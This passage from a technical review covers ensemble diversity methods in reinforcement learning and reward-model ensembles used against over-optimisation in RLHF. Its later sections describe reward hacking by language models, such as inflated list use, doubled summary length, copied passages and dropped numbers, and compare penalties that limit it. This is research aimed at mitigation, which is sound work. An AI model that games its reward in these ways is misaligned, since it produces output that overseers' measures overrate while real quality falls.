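Since the networks were nearly copies of each other, Sheikh and colleagues trained only two to five of them at each step. They chose the subset with a determinantal point process, a random selection rule that favours dissimilar items. The probability of choosing a subset is proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two networks with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². If networks 1 and 2 have similarity 0.9 and each has similarity 0.1 to network 3, the determinant is 0.19 for networks 1 and 2 and 0.99 for each of the other two pairs, so the rule picks networks 1 and 2 together only 9% of the time.

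The table gives the highest average return within 300,000 steps, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Task | All ten networks | Random subset | Dissimilar subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,543 ± 2,596 | 2,667 ± 2,263 | 3,167 ± 2,485 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,819 ± 1,445 | 9,474 ± 991 | 9,931 ± 819 |
| Hopper | 2,544 ± 1,468 | 2,375 ± 1,406 | 2,968 ± 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 2,414 ± 1,580 | 1,946 ± 1,288 | 2,802 ± 1,272 |

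Dissimilar subsets have the highest average on every task, but each lead over the full ensemble is smaller than its standard error. Sheikh and colleagues also tuned the size of the subset. The results support their more modest aim of matching REDQ with less than half the computation.

This selection may not preserve spread, because the rule picks the networks that differ most and then trains them all towards one shared target, which should draw them together.

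### Different values and different behaviour

A repulsive term on Q-values changes an ensemble member's behaviour only if it changes which action that member values most. If one member values two actions at 10 and 9 and another values them at 20 and 19, the standard deviation is 5 for each action, but both members choose the first. If the values are 10 and 9.9 for one member and 9.9 and 10 for the other, the standard deviation is only 0.05, but the members choose different actions.

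Differences in behaviour between ensemble members also have a drawback. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained ensembles of ten agents that took turns acting and learned from a shared store of experience. They used bootstrapped DQN on 55 Atari games and an ensemble of soft actor-critic agents, which handle continuous actions, on four simulated robots. They tested both individual members and the combined ensemble.

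In most of the Atari games and on three of the four robots, individual ensemble members did worse than an agent trained alone. All the agents had the same amount of data and the same network capacity. Combining the members by vote or by averaging their actions often made up for this.

In most games where Lin and colleagues' voting ensemble beat a single agent, its individual members did much worse than that agent, so most of the gain came from voting and not from better exploration. This changes how to interpret the success of bootstrapped DQN, although the comparison is not exact because the original Atari version shared most layers between heads, while Lin and colleagues used separate networks.

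#### Why members learn poorly from each other's data

When ten ensemble members share their data, each generates only a tenth of the data it learns from. If a member overestimates the value of an action that the others rarely take, the shared data will seldom correct the error, so the member is partly in the position of an offline agent.

Lin and colleagues isolated this effect with two agents. An active agent acted in 90% of the episodes and a passive agent in the other 10%. Both trained on the same batches, so any gap between them must come from who generated the data. The passive agent did much worse, by about as much as ensemble members fall short of a single agent. Games with a large gap in one experiment also tended to have a large gap in the other. This is good evidence that learning from other agents' data is enough to cause the loss in performance.

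The experiment is not evidence against wide coverage of states and actions, because both agents had the same coverage. Ensemble members did better than the passive agent, although most of their data came from nine different policies instead of one. Lin and colleagues infer that the wider coverage probably helps a great deal, but that the difficulty of learning from such data hides the benefit.

Lin et al. (2022), in *Unleashing the Potential of Data Sharing in Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report more favourable results for shared data. On continuous control tasks, even the worst agent could match or beat the previous best once it had access to the others' experience. Learning could become unstable when agents had trained too much on early data, but periodically resetting them solved this.

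#### Remedies

Storing more experience reduced the loss on two of the robots but not consistently on Atari. Using fewer ensemble members or sharing more layers improved individual members but also made them more alike, so voting helped less.

Lin and colleagues therefore proposed cross-ensemble representation learning (CERL), which keeps the networks separate. Each member gets extra output heads trained to predict the other members' Q-values. The member never uses these heads to act, but training them improves the features it uses for its own estimates. With ten members on Atari, the extra heads add at most 5% to the number of parameters.

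On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, CERL cut the gap between individual ensemble members and a single agent from about 3,000 points to about 500. In both sets of tasks, the combined ensemble with CERL did better than the ensemble without it and better than a single agent. Lin and colleagues suggest that an explicit diversity term could be combined with CERL and shared layers when separate networks would be too large.

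The curse concerns ensembles with several policies. Algorithms such as REDQ use many Q-networks but only one policy, which generates all the data. A repulsive term can widen the spread of their Q-values without making any member learn from another policy's behaviour. But such an agent has to use the spread in some other way to explore, for example by adding it to the mean Q-value.

### Repulsion between policies

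*Stein Variational Policy Gradient* (2017) applies SVGD directly to behaviour. Each sample is the weight vector of a policy, and the kernel keeps the policies apart while they improve. As *Application of variational policy gradient to atomic-scale materials synthesis* (2020) gives the update, the samples move towards a distribution proportional to

q₀(θ) exp(J(θ)/α),

where J is the expected return of the policy with weights θ, q₀ is a prior, and α sets how much variety to allow.

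The parameter α controls how widely the agent searches, and the spread of these policies does not reflect epistemic uncertainty. For example, if J is −θ²/2 and the prior is flat, the target distribution has variance α however many episodes the agent has seen. More data makes the estimate of J more accurate but does not narrow the distribution.

The 2017 paper reports that adding the method to two standard policy-learning algorithms raised average returns on continuous control tasks. This does not show that repulsion caused the gain, because SVGD also lets the policies share gradients. Repulsion may contribute little in high dimensions. For 16 policies with 10,000 weights each, the earlier formula for a normal target, (ln n)/d, gives a standard deviation less than 2% of the correct one.

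Researchers still use the method. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) applies it to robots that get little feedback on whether they have succeeded. The paper credits the kernel with both sharing information and keeping the policies from collapsing.

### What would change for Q-functions

If the same update were applied to Q-functions, the Bellman error would replace the return. The sum of this error grows with the number of recorded steps, so the target distribution would narrow as data arrived. The spread of the samples could then represent epistemic uncertainty instead.

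However, SVGD shares gradients between networks, which conflicts with the separate targets that deep exploration needs. Suppose two Q-networks both estimate 10 for the only input in a batch, but their own targets are 8 and 12. If each follows its own target, their estimates move apart, and bootstrapping passes the disagreement back to earlier states. Under function-space SVGD, the kernel between identical outputs is 1, so each network receives the average of the two gradients, which are equal and opposite and cancel. The repulsion between identical outputs is also zero, so both networks stay at 10.

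The density-estimate update of D'Angelo and Fortuin avoids this problem because each member follows its own gradient. It is therefore the more natural choice for exploration, although SVGD recovered more of the correct variance in the two-member example with a fixed target.

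## Experiments with reward models trained on human preferences

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a response. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each response a number r. Under the usual assumption, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

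so a difference of 1 means 73%. Training maximises the probability of the choices that people made. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with higher rewards, or they use best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the estimated reward keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. With an ensemble of reward models, developers can subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean reward, as in the lower confidence bound for Q-values.

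A reward model trains on recorded human choices instead of its own estimates, so there is no bootstrapping and errors do not carry back to earlier states. Otherwise the problem is like that of an offline agent. The dataset is fixed, training pushes the language model towards responses whose reward is overestimated, and the penalty works only if the ensemble members disagree about responses unlike those in the data.

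Some of the spread among reward models can also be meaningless. If one member gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1 and another gives them 12 and 11, both predict the same preference, but the spread is 5 for each response. A repulsive term on the raw rewards could increase this spread without making any prediction worse. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent such shifts by penalising the squared sum of the two rewards, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

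### A diversity term for LoRA ensembles

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds an explicit diversity term. The five ensemble members share one pretrained language model and differ only in small adapters, trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The pretrained weight matrix W stays fixed, and each member adds its own product BA to it. A projects the input onto a few directions, and B maps the result to the output. Training starts with A random and B at zero, so the adapters initially have no effect and create no disagreement between members.

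The diversity term stacks the members' A matrices on top of each other and computes

(nuclear norm of the stack) / (Frobenius norm of the stack).

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing the nuclear norm by it stops the term from rewarding larger weights. Training maximises this ratio along with the fit to the human choices. Suppose there are two members, each with a single row in A, and the first member's row is (1, 0).

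| Second member's row | Singular values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.41 and 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.26 and 0.63 | 1.34 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| (−1, 0) | 1.41 and 0 | 1 |

The ratio is highest when the rows are perpendicular. Like the weight-norm penalties of Sheikh and Bölöni, it depends only on the weights. If both members have the same B, the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have opposite effects on every input, but their ratio is the same as for identical rows. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the highest ratio, although they have the same effect on the input (1, 1).

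The printed objective fits only the members' average reward to the human choices. This corresponds to negative correlation learning with λ = 1, where disagreement is not penalised as long as the average is right. The data therefore do little to keep the spread of their rewards small on familiar responses.

#### Accuracy and calibration

Zhai and colleagues measured each reward model's calibration error and how often it ranked a pair of responses correctly. They used a small model on summaries of forum posts and a larger one on conversations with an assistant.

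| Reward model | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large | Calibration error, small | Calibration error, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, all weights trained | 69.4% | 68.5% | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| Plain LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 71.0% | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Diverse LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 72.0% | 0.481 | 0.485 |

The diversity term did not reduce accuracy, and on the larger model it raised it by one percentage point. The calibration errors are oddly high, since a model that reported 50% confidence for every pair would have an error of only about 0.2 here. They are also computed from the rewards rather than the spread, so they do not test whether the members disagree where they should.

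#### Spread and over-optimisation

Zhai and colleagues trained a language model against each ensemble's mean reward and tracked the ensemble's spread as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grew. The plain ensemble's spread rose quickly up to a divergence of about 50, which made good responses hard to distinguish from those of over-optimised models, whose divergence was roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's spread rose more gradually, which is better for a penalty. However, Zhai and colleagues reported no detection score for this comparison, and each ensemble rated responses from a different language model.

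Diversity alone did not prevent over-optimisation. When the language model maximised the diverse ensemble's mean reward, its score eventually fell under a "gold" reward model, a larger model used in place of human judgement. Penalising the reward by subtracting the ensemble's spread eliminated this fall in the summary task, over four random seeds. The runs with and without the penalty both used the diverse ensemble, so they show the value of the penalty but not of the diversity term. The right comparison for testing diversity would be a plain LoRA ensemble with the same penalty.

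Zhai and colleagues note that computing the nuclear norm slows training and that the penalty can be too strong for good responses that differ only a little from the data.

### Ensembles without a diversity term

Plain ensembles can also prevent over-optimisation, at least in a simulated setting. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds for the output layer and the order of the examples. A gold reward model generated the preference labels, and in some experiments Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of them to imitate disagreement between people.

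The experiments compared three ways of combining an ensemble's rewards: the mean, the lowest reward, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n sampling, neither the lowest reward nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation, even with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

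Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it on their own, but preventing it also required a small penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

With noisy labels, the variance between the plain ensemble's members grew about 2.5 times when the language model maximised the mean reward alone, but only about 20% when it was also penalised for variance. The members therefore differed enough for the penalty to have an effect, even though they were trained without repulsion.

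This test is easier than real use because the gold reward model defines what counts as a good response. If the gold model scores long answers too highly and the ensemble learns to do the same, the error doesn't show up in the results. Zhai and colleagues' summary task has the same limitation because they also relabelled its data with their gold model.

### Differences from pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two sources of ensemble diversity, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. In a pretrain ensemble, the five members come from different pretraining runs, with different starting weights and samples of text. In a finetune ensemble, they share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

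All the reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data but often chose different responses. When the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining agreed 57% of the time and two with different pretraining agreed 40% of the time.

The table gives the win rate for responses chosen by mean reward. The win rate is the share of prompts where a larger reward model scores the chosen response higher than one from the original language model.

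| Task | Size of reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | Small | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | Medium | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | Large | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | Small | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | Medium | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
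| Assistant, best of 32 | Large | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble did best in every row. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and may share some of their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge. Pretrain ensembles still did better on summaries under this second judge, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task.

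Most of the benefit came from averaging. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean lowered the large pretrain ensemble's win rate from 90.0% to 89.5% on summaries and from 81.6% to 79.7% on the assistant task. Conservative ways of combining rewards mattered more in Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels.

Reinforcement learning showed the limits of both ensembles. The next table gives the judge's reward on the assistant task for ensembles of small reward models, at two strengths of the KL penalty.

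| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean minus one spread | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus one spread | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Weakening the KL penalty lets the language model optimise harder, and quality fell in every row of the table. Using reward models with different pretraining limited the fall much more than subtracting the spread of their scores did. With medium-sized reward models, only the single model's score fell on this task.

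A LoRA ensemble is a finetune ensemble because all its members share a pretrained model. Zhai and colleagues' diversity term makes the members' fine-tuning updates differ more but leaves the shared pretrained weights unchanged. The term would have to compensate for the missing pretraining diversity, and their experiments include no pretrain ensemble for comparison.

### Errors that all members share

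Eisenstein and colleagues found five reward hacks that even pretrain ensembles did not prevent:

- On the assistant task, about half of the responses became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of forum posts doubled in length.
- These summaries also copied longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries of news articles, trained for factual accuracy, became very short.
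- The news summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

All the reward models favoured these changes. In the forum data, people preferred slightly longer summaries. Every model extended this trend to lengths far beyond the data, so the extrapolation could not be detected from disagreement between the models.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate this problem into two parts. Suppose each of N members has an error c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all members and the uⱼ are independent with equal variance. Then

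variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/N,

expected squared spread = Var(u) × (N − 1)/N.

The spread contains no information about c, the error that all members share. With five members, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25, where u is each member's own error, the average's error has a variance of 1.05 and the expected squared spread is 0.2. If a repulsive term raises Var(u) to 1 without changing c, the expected squared spread rises to 0.8, but the variance of the average's error also rises to 1.2. The members' errors become less correlated only because each member becomes less accurate.

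Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all five members give a list a reward of 3, its true quality could be 3 or 1. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Noise in a single outside measure looks exactly like a shared error, so they propose using two measures whose errors are independent.

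A repulsive term could still help if it widened the spread more for hacked responses than for ordinary ones. Suppose every member overrates a list by 2, and repulsion changes their errors to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The mean error is still 2 and the spread is 0.71, so subtracting one spread from the mean score leaves the list overrated by 1.29. If ordinary responses have no average error but get the same spread, the penalty lowers both scores equally and the list keeps its unfair advantage of 2.

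Applying repulsion to the language model's own responses might produce the necessary contrast, much as Yu and colleagues applied their bonus at the policy's actions. Zhai and colleagues' term acts on weights and does not target particular responses. Even a term applied to the right responses would penalise good responses that are unfamiliar.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent reward ensembles mostly preserve differences between members instead of pushing them apart. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward uncertainty, includes an ensemble of small output networks, or heads, on one pretrained model. Each head fits the human choices separately, with a penalty for moving away from its own random starting weights. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, also regularises its heads to prevent collapse and adds a term that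 stops their outputs from drifting apart by constants. Osband and colleagues found that a similar weight penalty on whole Q-networks worked less well than random prior functions, though small heads may be easier to control through their weights.

Other methods change the training instead. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), which trains drones from human comparisons, resets ensemble members because they can otherwise converge to similar predictions. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of language-model policies and finds that giving each member a different random weighting of the data is essential for diversity. Raising the rank of each LoRA adapter from 16 to 256 also made the policies more diverse.

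To save computation, many ensembles share most of their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward heads on one language model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads limited over-optimisation about as well as three separate reward models. But members with a shared base also share its errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) makes this point about an ensemble that predicts robot motion, whose members share 89% of their parameters. Separate networks of the same total size seemed to do better, but the difference was too small for the experiment to confirm.

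Direct evidence on explicit diversity terms is discouraging, though it comes from language models that predict text rather than reward models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), a strong diversity reward increased one measure of spread by 2.3 to 2.7 times, but the members' higher losses offset 93% to 106% of the increase. The reward applied to text from the training data, where earlier sections also found repulsion most likely to do harm.

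*RewardUQ* found that the reward model's size and starting point had the largest effect on performance. It suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. A literature search covering 2025 and 2026 found no study that compared a reward-model ensemble with a repulsive term to an otherwise identical ensemble without one, using the same uncertainty penalty for both.
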